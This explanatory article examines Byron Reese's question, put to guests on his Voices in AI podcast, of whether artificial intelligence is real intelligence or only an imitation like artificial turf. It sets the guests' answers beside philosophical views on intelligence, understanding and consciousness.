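# Byron Reese on whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence or only simulated

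## What is Reese asking when he compares AI to artificial turf?

Byron Reese is an American technology entrepreneur and author who hosted the interview podcast Voices in AI from 2017 to 2021. On the podcast, he asked whether artificial intelligence is called artificial because people made it or because it only imitates intelligence, the way artificial turf imitates grass. The answer depends on what a person thinks intelligence is, and the people who build AI disagree about that.

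Reese was then chief executive and publisher of Gigaom, the technology research firm that published and sponsored the podcast. Each episode was an interview with a single guest. Early guests on Voices in AI included Yoshua Bengio and Jeff Dean, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, as well as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the science fiction writers Robert J. Sawyer and Daniel H. Wilson. According to Metacast's directory listing, *Voices in AI*, the show reached episode 118 on 12 January 2021.

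In a 2020 interview for *The Fourth Age*, an episode of the anthropology podcast This Anthro Life, Reese said that he had worked in technology since the 1990s but had taken up AI out of personal curiosity, with no financial or professional reason. It intrigued him that intelligence has no agreed definition. He added that life and death have none either, yet people know that they exist.

The interview took its title from his book *The Fourth Age* (Simon & Schuster, 2018), which covers questions such as "Are you a machine?" and "Could a computer feel anything?" Reese explained the book's historical argument to his hosts as a story of outsourcing. Cooking fires took over part of digestion, writing took over part of memory, and AI and robots may now take over thought and action. Someone who writes down a telephone number no longer has to remember it, but nobody thinks the paper remembers it.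 The outsourcing story leaves open whether a machine that takes over a person's thinking is itself thinking, and this is what Reese is asking with the turf comparison.

### How he worded it

Reese compared AI to artificial turf in episode 112, released on 30 April 2020, when he interviewed David Weinberger, who writes about how technology affects ideas. According to Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with David Weinberger* (2020), Weinberger was there to discuss the nature of AI and his book *Everyday Chaos*. In the transcript excerpt of Voices in AI's *Episode 112*, Reese began by asking Weinberger to define intelligence, and Weinberger said that he tried not to. Reese then asked what he called a slightly different question: is AI artificial because we made it, or "because it's not really intelligence, like artificial turf"? Turf is not really grass, he said, and perhaps AI is just something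 that can mimic intelligence, "or is there a difference?"

Reese is asking which of two meanings "artificial" has in "artificial intelligence." It could mean that AI is real intelligence that people have built, or that AI only looks like intelligence, as artificial turf only looks like grass. His phrase "because we made it" does not quite separate the two meanings, since people make turf as well. The difference is whether the thing people made is also the real thing. This is why Weinberger could reply, without contradicting himself, that AI is artificial in both ways.

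At the end of his question, Reese asked whether there is a difference between mimicking intelligence and having it. If there isn't, then "artificial" in the sense of "imitation" describes nothing, because a good enough mimic of intelligence would be intelligent. When Weinberger said that there was a difference, Reese asked him to explain how a machine could only mimic intelligence without being intelligent. He was asking both which sense of "artificial" is true of AI and whether an imitation of intelligence that is not intelligence is even possible.

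Reese used nearly the same words when speaking alone. Besides the podcast, he recorded a daily one-minute talk, the AI Minute. In one that Gigaom labelled June 20, without a year, he opened with "I often talk about the word artificial". He then gave the same two options, that AI is artificial because we made it, or that it is artificial in the way turf is, which "just looks like" grass. The change from mimicking to looking like matters a little, because turf needs only a surface to look like grass, while a machine has to do things to mimic intelligence, such as answer questions or win games. It is much less obvious that a machine can do those things while only looking intelligent.

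That AI Minute also contains a third sense of the word, which is not in the Weinberger interview. People call someone artificial when they find that person insincere. Reese suggested that this might be the most accurate sense for a chatbot, because a chatbot that compliments someone's joke has not found the joke funny. This is a good observation, but it does not help to choose between the other two readings. An insincere person may well be clever, and flattery takes some intelligence. On Reese's description, the chatbot lacks amusement, but whether a thing without feelings can be intelligent is the point in dispute.

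Robert Brooker, chairman of the industrial software company WIN-911, had already drawn this distinction on 16 April 2020, two weeks before the Weinberger episode. In Voices in AI's *Episode 111*, Reese opened as usual by asking for a definition, and Brooker called the term ambiguous. He said that "artificial" could mean that the intelligence is not real, or that people have achieved intelligence without using a human brain. Reese replied with the example of a hurricane instead of turf. A computer can simulate a hurricane, he said, but no hurricane is there. He called this the difference between a simulation of something and an instantiation of it, meaning an actual instance, and asked which one AI is.

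The hurricane is a harsher comparison than the turf. Artificial turf does much of what grass does, since it covers the ground and a team can play football on it. A simulated hurricane has none of a real hurricane's effects, such as flooding or wind damage. But the comparison is also easier to resist, because some simulations do what the original does. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding two numbers really adds them, and its sum is as correct and useful as the calculator's. Whether AI has intelligence or only simulates it therefore depends on whether thinking is more like weather or more like arithmetic, which the hurricane comparison cannot settle by itself.

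Other episodes dealt with the same subject. Another guest wrote on the blog of Expensify, which makes expense-report software, that a conversation with Reese covered what the "artificial" in AI really means. According to Metacast's summaries, episode 105, with the entrepreneur Andrew Busey (23 January 2020), was about how we tell artificial intelligence from "real" intelligence, and episode 109, with the software executive Frank Holland (19 March 2020), was about how we define intelligence and try to mimic it. These summaries are evidence of the theme and date, but not of Reese's wording. When Reese interviewed Ahmad Abdulkader, an engineer who had worked on text understanding at Facebook, on Voices in AI, he said he liked to start by asking for a definition of AI because he had never heard two people give the same one.

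### Grass, flowers and light

In both versions of the turf comparison, Reese gave a vivid example of the imitation reading but none of the other reading, that AI is artificial because we made it. This tilts the question somewhat, since listeners who can picture a plastic lawn may well find imitation the more natural reading.

In 1988 the philosopher Robert Sokolowski compared artificial flowers with artificial light. People make both, but artificial flowers are only paper, while artificial light is real light that illuminates a room. He found the same contrast in a car, which really moves, though only because people built it to, while the artificial wood panelling on its dashboard burns and breaks as plastic does. Sokolowski wrote that critics of AI use "artificial" in the sense that fits the flowers, and its supporters use it in the sense that fits the light. On the supporters' view, a machine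 may think differently from a person, just as a car moves differently from a rabbit, and still be thinking.

The turf comparison assumes that performing well does not make a system intelligent, just as it does not make turf grass. Grass is a living plant that has cells, grows, and descends from other grasses. A manufacturer could improve artificial turf until it fooled a botanist standing over it, and it would be no closer to being grass. If intelligence is like grass in this respect, the achievements of AI systems, however impressive, do not count towards their being intelligent, but they are exactly what counts if intelligence is like light or motion.

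The comparison rests on the assumptions that intelligence requires something beyond performance and that machines lack it, but someone could accept one without the other. A diamond, like grass, is defined by its composition, so cut glass that sparkles as well as a diamond is still glass. But a diamond grown in a laboratory is a real diamond, because it has the right composition. Similarly, even if intelligence depends on what goes on inside a thing, showing that a machine cannot have it takes a further argument about what the inside must contain and why no machine could contain it.

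Thinking is also harder to check than light or grass. Sokolowski pointed out that no one has to prove that artificial light illuminates, because we can see that it does. Anyone in doubt about turf can pull up a blade. But Sokolowski observed that plastic panelling looks like wood only from a certain angle, and he worried that a conversation with a machine through a screen might be such an angle, more like a telephone call than like time spent with someone. The worry is fair, but it does not particularly support the view that AI only imitates intelligence, because the possibility that a partial view is hiding an imitation is no reason to think that a fuller view would expose one.

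### The terms the question needs

A person who groups intelligence with light and motion is usually using a *functional definition*, which defines intelligence by what a system can do, regardless of what it is made of or whether it feels anything. Abdulkader gave such a definition when he told Reese that AI is the ability of machines to perform cognitive tasks that humans can do or learn to do. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1950. As Reese described it to Brooker, Turing argued that if someone at a terminal cannot tell whether a person or a computer is replying, we have to say that the machine is thinking, even if it thinks differently from us.

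A functional definition of AI must specify which functions matter, and two people who agree that performance is the test may choose different ones. Abdulkader counted vision and understanding speech as cognitive tasks but not multiplying large numbers, so he denied that a pocket calculator is AI.

People who think AI imitates intelligence the way artificial turf imitates grass need to explain what it lacks. A leading candidate is *consciousness*, which means having experiences. Reese's usual example is temperature. He told the hosts of This Anthro Life that he feels warmth, while a thermometer only measures it. With Abdulkader he used the example of pain, saying that a person who stubs a toe feels something and a dropped iPhone presumably does not. Both times he asked whether this capacity is what makes people smart. Claiming that it is requires an argument, because intelligence and consciousness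 are different ideas. Someone can consistently hold that a chess program is intelligent and that it feels nothing.

Someone might instead think that intelligence depends on how a system arrives at its results, whether or not it is conscious. Reese leaned toward this view in another AI Minute, which Gigaom labelled June 19, where he said that computers do not figure things out any more than a river figures out its way to the ocean.

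Finally, the question could be about either of two kinds of machine. Reese complained on This Anthro Life in March 2020 that people use the term AI for two things with no more in common than a swimming pool and the game of pool. *Narrow AI* is a system that engineers build or train for one kind of task, such as playing Go or filtering spam. Reese said such a program looks for patterns in data about the past and uses them to make projections about the future. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine about as versatile as a person across intellectual tasks. His examples were C-3PO and Commander Data, from film and television. He said that nobody knew how to build such a machine, and that there was probably no link between the two technologies.

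Reese drew that line more than two years before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use, and a system that writes code, translates and discusses philosophy is hard to place on either side of it. The line still matters for the turf question. Someone may think that a spam filter merely imitates intelligence because it can do only one thing, a reason that would not apply to Commander Data. But if their reason is that the filter feels nothing, they would have to ask whether Commander Data feels anything, however many things he could do.

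## How does Reese define intelligence, and does narrow AI qualify?

Reese often points out that nobody agrees on what intelligence is, but his own view is fairly settled. In *Is an AGI Possible?* (2018), an excerpt from *The Fourth Age*, he wrote that being intelligent is about combining the things you can do in new ways, or using what you know from one of them to do "new task 10,001," rather than being able to do 10,000 different things. He thought that connecting a robot that vacuums rugs to one that picks stocks, one that drives a car and ten thousand others would produce nothing like an AGI, even if the result covered everything people do.

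When the journalist Wiltz asked Reese in August 2018 what an AGI would require, Reese answered that transfer learning was "the whole ball of wax" (*Who's Afraid of General AI?*, 2018). Transfer learning means using what one has learned in one situation to deal with another. His example was two identical trout, one in a river and one in a bottle of formaldehyde in a laboratory. People can say at once that the fish weigh the same, are at different temperatures and probably differ in colour, although hardly anyone has seen such a pair. Reese doubted that a computer could acquire this ability through machine learning, which finds patterns in data, because a fish has too many attributes and they combine in too many ways.

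*The Fourth Age* also contains accounts of intelligence that Reese does not endorse. He told Foerch, in *How AI Will Make Everybody—and Everything—Smarter*, that he had written a book "that never tells what I believe." In *The Case For and Against AGI*, another excerpt, Reese (2018) argued both sides. For supporters of AGI, he gave a functional definition, which he nicknamed "quacks like a duck," under which a machine that gives good answers in Chinese understands Chinese. For opponents, he argued that intelligence needs understanding and that computers only compute. On this view, a computer with a camera sees nothing, just as a lawn system's sensor detects that the lawn is dry without seeing it.

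Neither argument is evidence of Reese's own view. Speaking for himself on This Anthro Life in March 2020, he said a computer "doesn't see anything" and doesn't know anything, and that people talk as if it does because accurate language would be too burdensome. So he accepts at least that part of the opponents' case.

Reese also discussed other definitions with his guests. In 2017 he asked Bengio whether something has to respond to its environment to be intelligent, but didn't say whether he thought so himself. In April 2020, on Voices in AI, Brooker offered him a dictionary definition, the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills. Reese accepted it for the sake of argument and said that almost no AI met it, since new data changes what a program does without giving it new skills. Brooker thought that acquiring knowledge was an easier test than acquiring skills. A nematode worm, with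 302 neurons, learns to move towards a smell that indicates food and stops when the smell no longer indicates food. In an interview that Metacast dates to 23 November 2022, Reese said on the podcast Redefining AI that he had to think consciousness was also "wrapped up in intelligence," a much stronger requirement than coping with new tasks.

### What narrow AI can and cannot do

In the first *Fourth Age* excerpt, Reese wrote that "we set a pretty low bar for narrow AI." An AGI, by contrast, would need the whole range of human intelligence, including social and emotional intelligence, creativity and the ability to ponder the past and the future. He compared narrow AI to a zombie and AGI to Einstein, since both walk on two legs but the zombie will never pursue an education.

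In a December 2018 essay, *The Case Against a General AI in 2019*, Reese expected narrow AI to make huge strides, and thought that even if all progress stopped, people would still need decades to apply what they already had. On This Anthro Life, he explained that games suit such programs because they have few rules, a board of limited size and clear winners, so two copies of a program can learn by playing each other. He even described a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as creative. This is awkward if creativity is a mark of AGI, but his point was that the skill had little application outside the game.

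Reese's main complaint, which he put to Brooker, was that engineers have to spend a great deal of effort teaching a computer one thing and then largely start over to teach it another. "That doesn't seem like intelligence," he said. He also gave examples of machines failing at the one thing they were for. His airline's telephone system failed to recognise his frequent flyer number about half the time. When he asked two home assistants who designed the American flag, one named Betsy Ross, for the original flag, and the other named Robert Heft, for the fifty-star version. It bothered Reese that neither assistant could ask him which flag he meant.

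So Reese counts narrow AI as AI, but not as intelligent. He told Wiltz that he never thinks his iPhone is one percent as smart as he is, or even a billionth: "It just doesn't register on the smart scale."

A Stanford study panel took the opposite view in 2016. According to AI100's *Defining AI*, a calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind, and thermostats and Go programs belong on the same spectrum. This implies that a thermostat has a tiny amount of intelligence, which sounds odd. Reese's view also has a difficulty, because the ability to carry knowledge from one task to another comes in degrees, and a program that can carry over a little would seem to have a little of what he calls intelligence. If he thinks an iPhone has too little of this ability to count as intelligent, he needs to specify how much is enough.

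### A nickel or the sun

In October 2017, in Voices in AI's *A conversation with Yoshua Bengio* (2017), Reese described his favourite question for showing what machines lacked. Whenever he tried a chatbot, including those built to attempt the Turing test, he first asked which is bigger, a nickel or the sun. He had not found one that could answer, and he asked Bengio why the question was hard.

Bengio blamed a lack of common sense, meaning a general understanding of how the world works. People pick it up as children, and books rarely state it. They can also use it without being able to spell it out, just as anyone can recognise a chair but nobody can define one in a few equations. Reese asked whether researchers knew how to give a computer common sense and just hadn't finished doing it, and Bengio said they did not know how. He thought one ingredient would be better unsupervised learning,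 in which a computer learns without being told the right answers, much as a two-year-old learns that a dropped ball will fall without her parents teaching her any physics.

Reese kept asking whether a nickel or the sun is bigger. In the December 2018 essay, he wrote that any four-year-old could answer the question but no Turing test candidate he had met could. He raised it again with Douglas Lenat, who had spent 35 years directing Cyc, a project to write down common sense as millions of logical rules, such as that big things don't fit into smaller ones. Lenat explained on Voices in AI that the word "bigger" is part of the difficulty. A nickel held up to the eye can look larger than the sun, so a listener has to work out that the question is about actual size. Lenat said Cyc could answer it, although his team sometimes had to translate questions into formal logic first.

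By March 2020 Reese had changed his wording, telling This Anthro Life that "up until recently" he had never found a chatbot that could answer. He guessed that the programs failed because they matched up facts without a grasp of the whole. For example, a program might match a nickel with the sun because both are round, and conclude that they are probably the same.

Current chatbots answer the question easily, but Reese repeated it so often in public that the answer could be in their training text. Performance on less famous puzzles is better evidence. In an example Lenat gave Reese, Fred can't put the gift in the suitcase because it is too big, and the listener has to work out that "it" is the gift. Researchers had assembled sentences of this type into a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues reported in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022)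 that language models had scored above 90 percent on it by 2019.

Bengio was partly right about how this would happen. Language models do most of their learning by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, without anyone labeling the answers, which is close to the unsupervised learning he had hoped for. But they learned a great deal of common sense from writing, where he had said it was mostly implicit, and they did so without the physical experience a toddler gets from dropping things.

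### If nobody can define intelligence, is it a useful idea?

In April 2020, Reese interviewed Weinberger, a senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. If nobody can agree on what intelligence is, Reese asked, couldn't you argue that it doesn't really exist? How could it be "a useful concept at all"?

Weinberger replied that he would not judge whether something exists by whether our concept of it is clear, because most concepts turn out to be unclear when examined long enough. Nobody can define life precisely, he said, but the word is very useful for distinguishing the living from the dead. He thought the same was true of intelligence, and that trying to define things too precisely can be a mistake.

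The reply is sound and agrees with what Reese himself said about life and death on This Anthro Life a few weeks earlier.

People can tell a living horse from a dead one without a definition of life, but Reese notes in *The Fourth Age* that even scientists can't agree on whether viruses are alive. He expected the same disagreement about an AGI, which might grow, reproduce and respond to stimuli without breathing or being made of cells. AI may also be a borderline case of intelligence. If so, Weinberger can be right that the word "intelligence" is useful even though people have no agreed way to apply it to machines.

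### Three machines under three definitions

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once listed 71 definitions of intelligence. Three are enough to show how much the definition affects whether narrow AI counts as intelligent.

The loosest definition is the one Reese suggested to Bengio, that an intelligent thing responds to its environment. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson gave a stricter one, which AI100 adopts, that intelligence is what enables something to "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment." Legg and Marcus Hutter also required breadth, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." O'Reilly's *AI's dueling definitions* connects their wording with fears of superintelligence.

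Legg and Hutter also put their definition into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward an agent π can expect in an environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula defines intelligence functionally, as success across many environments, and has no term for what the agent is made of or whether it feels anything.

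| Machine | Responds to its environment | Appropriately and with foresight | Achieves goals in many environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Appropriately, but without foresight | No |
| Go program | Yes, if a board counts | Yes, within the game | No |
| General-purpose AI agent of 2026 | Yes | Often, but not reliably | Yes, in work done on a computer |

The thermostat meets only the loosest definition, which a mousetrap would also meet. The Go program fits Nilsson's definition well because it looks many moves ahead, but it fails Legg and Hutter's because it can only play Go. The agent, a language model that can browse the web, write code and use other software, has some claim to intelligence under all three definitions.

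Reese's definition classifies the thermostat and the Go program the same way as Legg and Hutter's, but the two definitions can give different results for other systems. Legg and Hutter count success however a machine achieves it, so ten thousand connected narrow systems could score well on their measure. Reese would still deny that the combined system was intelligent unless it could handle a task nobody had built it for.

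### What has changed since 2020

Reese's complaint that engineers had to start over for each new task was fair to the AI of the time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 definition of narrow AI as systems that perform "particular functions" that once required human intelligence. This definition no longer describes the leading systems. A user can ask one model to translate a letter, fix a program and plan a journey without anyone retraining it between tasks.

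*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives a rough measure of this breadth. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

Under a functional definition that values breadth, a score on the index is direct evidence of intelligence, and a higher score means more of it. The agents of October 2025 could attempt many kinds of project but rarely did one as well as a professional. The index also covers only remote work, so it doesn't measure skills such as nursing or repairing a roof.

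The score is harder to interpret under Reese's definition because a freelance project may be new to the agent in its details and still resemble thousands of examples in its training data. A success rate doesn't measure how far a project differs from what the agent has already encountered, so we can't use it to tell whether the agent is doing a new task or a variation on a familiar one. But stored skill alone becomes a less plausible explanation as the projects become more varied, since the agent has to fit its skills to each client's request.

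On Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described a split between those who believe AI is smarter than humans and those who think it is nowhere near human-like intelligence. Better scores might reduce that disagreement among people who define intelligence by performance. But they would not persuade someone who, like Reese in 2022, thinks consciousness is part of intelligence, because an agent could complete every project on the index without feeling anything.

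## How did his podcast guests answer?

Reese asked only some of his guests about the word "artificial." He asked David Weinberger and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati whether AI is really intelligence, and Robert Brooker raised the word's ambiguity himself. Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Wolfram only gave definitions, while Oren Etzioni and Douglas Lenat touched on the subject while describing their research. These last four guests' comments are relevant to the turf comparison, but none of them was choosing between its two options.

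### Guests who discussed the word "artificial"

Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, was then president of the main professional society for AI researchers. He told Voices in AI that AI is the quest to make machines behave in ways that we would call intelligent in a human. Reese objected that this would make his lawn sprinkler intelligent, since it comes on when the grass is dry, which is when he would have turned it on himself. Kambhampati accepted that a sprinkler is a little intelligent, but thought a system is more intelligent if it builds internal models of its surroundings and adapts to them.

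Kambhampati added a joke about an AI researcher who thinks the thermos flask is civilisation's greatest invention because it keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold. "How does it know?" the researcher asks. Kambhampati meant that whether something counts as intelligent depends partly on the observer.

Reese then asked whether AI is artificial "in the sense that it's not really intelligence," which is only the half of his usual question about imitation. Kambhampati answered with the history of the name. John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s, apparently couldn't stand Norbert Wiener, who called his own similar work cybernetics, so McCarthy wanted any other name. Kambhampati thought McCarthy used "artificial" to mean the opposite of biological, since the aim was for machines to recreate behaviour already found in people and some animals. He also knew the word's unflattering meaning,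 as colleagues used to ask whether he worked on artificial intelligence because he lacked the natural kind.

So Kambhampati took "artificial" to mean made by people. But the history of the name is evidence of what McCarthy hoped to build, not of whether anyone has built it. And because Kambhampati defined AI by behaviour, his definition can't distinguish a machine that is intelligent from one that only behaves intelligently. He accepted this, and told Reese that the right response in the right conditions was good enough for AI. That is a reasonable goal for an engineer, but someone who thinks AI only imitates intelligence, as artificial turf imitates grass, could have the same goal.

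Brooker made the same choice in April 2020, for a different reason. He told Voices in AI that most people in the field take AI to be real intelligence achieved without a human brain, because that interpretation is more useful. A definition's usefulness is a good reason to prefer it, but weak evidence that the machines fit it.

David Barrett, the founder of Expensify, also discussed the word "artificial" with Reese. According to Expensify, they talked about the importance of what is in front of the curtain rather than what is behind it. This suggests an emphasis on performance, but it is unclear which reading of the word Barrett preferred.

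Weinberger, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, heard the full turf question in episode 112, also in April 2020, and said that AI was artificial in both ways. This amounts to choosing imitation, because turf is artificial in both ways too. But when Reese asked how a machine could mimic intelligence without having it, Weinberger no longer chose a side. He said that it depended on how you define intelligence, and that this wasn't the burning question for him.

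He was more interested in why people ask. Sometimes, he said, they want to know whether they need to treat a machine as they treat other people and care what happens to it. At other times they want to know whether it is doing something advanced that people do with their minds. Nobody calls an abacus intelligent, although people count with it. He thought we are more tempted to wonder whether a machine is intelligent when we can't see how it works.

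That seems right as psychology, but it is a poor guide to which machines are intelligent. If a machine were intelligent only because its workings were hidden, it would stop being intelligent once an engineer published a diagram of them. Similarly, people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

Weinberger has also argued that people understand themselves through the big technology of their time. In remarks that the Berkman Klein Center quoted from the episode, he said that people used to feel under pressure, but after computers arrived they began to feel that they were processing information and suffering from information overload. He wondered what it would be like to understand ourselves in terms of machine learning. If people came to describe their own thinking that way, they might find it harder to say what a machine's thinking lacked, even if the machines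 had not changed. In another interview, Plutopia News Network's *David Weinberger on AI*, he was less worried about AI becoming conscious and hostile than about how it changes our ideas of knowledge and of ourselves.

### Intelligence as knowledge put to use

Bengio was the first guest on Voices in AI, on 2 October 2017. He said the goal of AI is to build machines that can do things humans can do, and that such machines need knowledge about the world and the ability to use it. When Reese asked whether an intelligent thing also has to respond to its environment, Bengio said not necessarily. He imagined a very intelligent search engine that understood all kinds of things but had no body, and no environment apart from people's queries.

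On Bengio's definition, something can be very intelligent in one area and not in another. He thought a mouse was very intelligent in its own surroundings, and that he or Reese probably wouldn't survive long if they had to control its muscles from inside its head. This definition is more favorable to narrow AI than Reese's view, because a program that knows a great deal about one thing can be intelligent about that thing.

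Bengio's definition implies that AI can be real intelligence, since it doesn't matter who or what has the knowledge. But the definition relies on the word "knowledge," and Reese denies that a computer knows anything. Bengio can exclude a printed encyclopedia, because it contains a lot of information but does nothing with it. A search engine that uses its information to give good answers is harder to exclude, and someone who says it knows nothing needs to explain what else knowing requires.

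Lenat gave a similar definition in *A Conversation with Doug Lenat* (Voices in AI, June 2019). When Reese asked him to explain his project on common sense, Lenat began by saying that intelligence is not just having knowledge but knowing when and how to apply it, and then applying it successfully. He said that some programs researchers built in the 1970s had only "the veneer of intelligence." According to Lenat, these programs could be the world's best at deciding what kind of meningitis a patient had, but if someone described a rusted-out old car to one, it would name the kind of meningitis the car probably had.

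This explains better than Weinberger's answer how a machine could mimic intelligence without having it. A program can give excellent answers within a limited range without understanding why they are right, and questions outside that range reveal the lack of understanding. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave another example in Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Oren Etzioni*, the podcast's second episode, in October 2017. If someone put the number three in a question-answering program's table of facts, he said, the program would report that a year has three seconds, whereas a person would say that this makes no sense.

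But in both examples, imitation is a fault of particular programs that engineers might fix, whereas better artificial turf is still not grass. Current chatbots would not diagnose a car with meningitis or accept a three-second year. By Lenat's and Etzioni's tests, this is evidence that the chatbots are intelligent, though both men would also want to ask many less obvious questions.

Kambhampati explained why people are so easily misled about what machines can do. When a person does one thing well, we assume they can do related things too, and we have a sense of how they might fail. We assume the same about machines. He described image-recognition programs that could sort pictures into thousands of categories but would confidently call a school bus an ostrich after someone added noise too faint for a person to notice. One good answer from a machine is therefore weaker evidence of general ability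 than the same answer from a person.

### Can a computer understand anything?

Reese described to Etzioni the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters in books, copies out the replies the books prescribe, and hands them back without knowing whether he is discussing cholera or coffee beans. Reese asked whether a computer can understand anything if this is all it does.

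Etzioni agreed that when you look inside the system, it doesn't seem to understand anything, and neither do a computer's wires and chips. But he said the same is true of a brain, which contains neurons, hormones and chemical processes, and no single neuron understands anything. He concluded that understanding emerges from a complex system, which could be built from neurons or circuits.

Etzioni's comparison defeats one argument for the imitation reading, that computers can't understand because none of their parts do, since the same argument would prove that people don't understand anything. But the comparison doesn't show that circuits can produce understanding. Each of us knows from our own case that a brain can, and we have no such evidence about chips. Searle's supporters can also say that the brain has some causal power that a program lacks.

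Reese asked whether Etzioni meant strong or weak emergence, then moved on to another project before Etzioni could answer. A weakly emergent property may be surprising, but it follows from what the parts do, as a traffic jam follows from the movements of the cars. A strongly emergent property could not be predicted even from complete knowledge of the parts. If understanding is weakly emergent, a machine whose parts are organised in the right way will have it, but if it is strongly emergent, copying a brain's organisation in silicon might not be enough.

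Etzioni thought that real machine understanding was possible, but that the programs he knew in 2017 had very little of it. His institute's program Aristo answered about 80 percent of fourth-grade multiple-choice science questions without diagrams, and about 60 percent of all the questions, which he called a D. He also said that AlphaGo could not tell you it had won a game of Go, because it wasn't conscious. He called himself a materialist, by which he meant that people are made of atoms and molecules, and he expected machines eventually to match human intelligence and be conscious.

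### Are hurricanes intelligent?

Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of the software Mathematica, gave Reese the most unusual definition of intelligence. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Stephen Wolfram* (29 May 2018), he compared defining intelligence to defining life. We can recognise life on Earth because all of it shares a history and has features such as RNA and cell membranes, but we don't know what life is in the abstract. He said human intelligence is likewise tied to a shared history. In his view, intelligence in the abstract requires sufficiently sophisticated computation, so something that can only add two numbers wouldn't qualify.

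Reese pointed out that Wolfram regards hurricanes, icicles and DNA as computational, and Wolfram agreed. "And so they're all intelligent?" Reese asked. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Wolfram had said that sophisticated computation was necessary for intelligence, not that it was sufficient.

Still, Wolfram's other statements come close to a yes. Two months earlier, in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, Wolfram (2018) had said that there is intelligence in many places in the universe that doesn't happen to be aligned with ours. In November 2019 he returned to Reese's podcast for its hundredth episode, Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Stephen Wolfram* (2019). While discussing what has a mind, he said he had once planned to give his religion as "animist" on a visa application, until his children said it would only cause trouble. His reason was what he calls the principle of computational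 equivalence, which holds that almost any process that isn't obviously simple performs a computation as sophisticated as any other, so that the weather is in many ways as much like a mind as a brain is.

Wolfram had not changed his mind by late 2025. In *Future of Science Technology QA November 14 2025 Transcript* (2025), he compared a neural network trained on images that people find familiar with one whose connections have random strengths. He said the random network's computation is just as sophisticated, but we can't understand it because it doesn't resemble what our own brains do.

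If intelligence is computation, a computer that carries out the same computation as an intelligent thing isn't merely simulating intelligence. On this view, the simulated hurricane that Reese described to Brooker is a poor comparison.

The definition includes too much. People who ask whether a chatbot is really intelligent want to know whether it has something that the weather lacks. Wolfram can reply that it does, because people have trained it to be like them. But then most of what we care about is in the likeness to human thought, and we still have to decide which likenesses matter. Wolfram had noticed how hard that is. He told Reese in a July 2015 interview that machines had managed almost every task proposed as a test of human-level intelligence, usually by methods utterly different from ours (Wolfram, 2015, *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*).

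### From intelligence to experience

Reese often responded to a definition of intelligence by asking about consciousness. With Kambhampati, he imagined a computer with a heat sensor and a program that plays a recording of someone saying "Ouch!" when the temperature reaches five hundred degrees. He said we know that this is different from burning a finger. He suggested that experiencing life may be what gives us our intelligence, and that something without experience may have no way to grow and develop.

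Kambhampati replied that people's experiences differ too. Arizonans don't particularly mind 105 degrees Fahrenheit, and some people taste something when they see a colour. Reese rightly objected that people having different experiences is not the same as a computer having none. Kambhampati then said that experience can't be measured and that AI aims at behaviour. He argued that machines may not need human experience, just as aeroplanes don't need to flap their wings. This was his better reply, because Reese's suggestion is partly a prediction about what machines without experience will fail to learn. If such machines learn to do what people do, the prediction is wrong.

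Kambhampati did accept imitated emotion. He said that a machine that deals with people has to "at least fake" emotions, and that Microsoft's paper-clip assistant was unpopular partly because it was always chirpy. Reese cited Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and came to think that a computer saying "I understand" is telling a lie, since there is no "I" and no understanding. Kambhampati answered that people fake emotional responses too, for instance when they hide an urge to laugh at a sad story. But a person who does this usually has other feelings and knows what sadness is, so the comparison doesn't fully answer Weizenbaum.

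Bengio separated intelligence from consciousness more clearly. When Reese asked him whether general intelligence requires consciousness, he said that it depended on the kind of intelligence. A really smart encyclopedia could answer any question without a sense of self, while a robot would need to know where it was and how to avoid damage. He thought that such a robot would have primitive emotions, meaning some way of knowing whether it was reaching its objectives, and that consciousness comes in degrees. Reese uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, such as feeling pain, which a robot could lack even if it detected damage and moved away.

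Lenat told Reese that it doesn't matter whether people or programs are "really" conscious, only how they act. Reese disagreed, using the example of a robot that disarms bombs. If the robot feels pain, he said, he can't send it to be blown up, because its life is as precious as a human's. If it is an automaton that merely says it is conscious, he can ignore it as he would a tape recorder. Lenat then strongly agreed that this was important, and said he expected people to face AIs that complain and beg.

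Reese's example is a strong argument that consciousness matters to how we should treat a machine, which is what Weinberger thought people often want to know. But it doesn't support the view that intelligence requires consciousness, since the robot that feels pain and the one that feels nothing may be equally good at disarming bombs.

Lenat also told a story about his friend Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who wrote a program that did nothing except ring a bell and ask the computer's operator for more time. The operator kept granting it for about half an hour before stopping the program. Lenat said we feel no sympathy for the program because we know how it worked. He thought people might also have reason to treat AIs differently from animals, since they could back up and copy an AI, so switching it off wouldn't really kill it. That may be true, but if an AI could feel pain, a backup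 would not reduce it.

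## Why does Reese doubt that machines can have real intelligence?

Reese believes that people are not machines, so no machine will ever do what a person does. He explained this on Redefining AI, a podcast from the software company Squirro, in November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out.

Reese said that the whole dispute about AI depends on whether people are machines. If they are, he said, someone will eventually build a mechanical person, and its capability will double every two years. If they are not, "no machine can ever do what a person does." He added that he believes people are not machines, though *The Fourth Age* isn't trying to convince anybody of anything.

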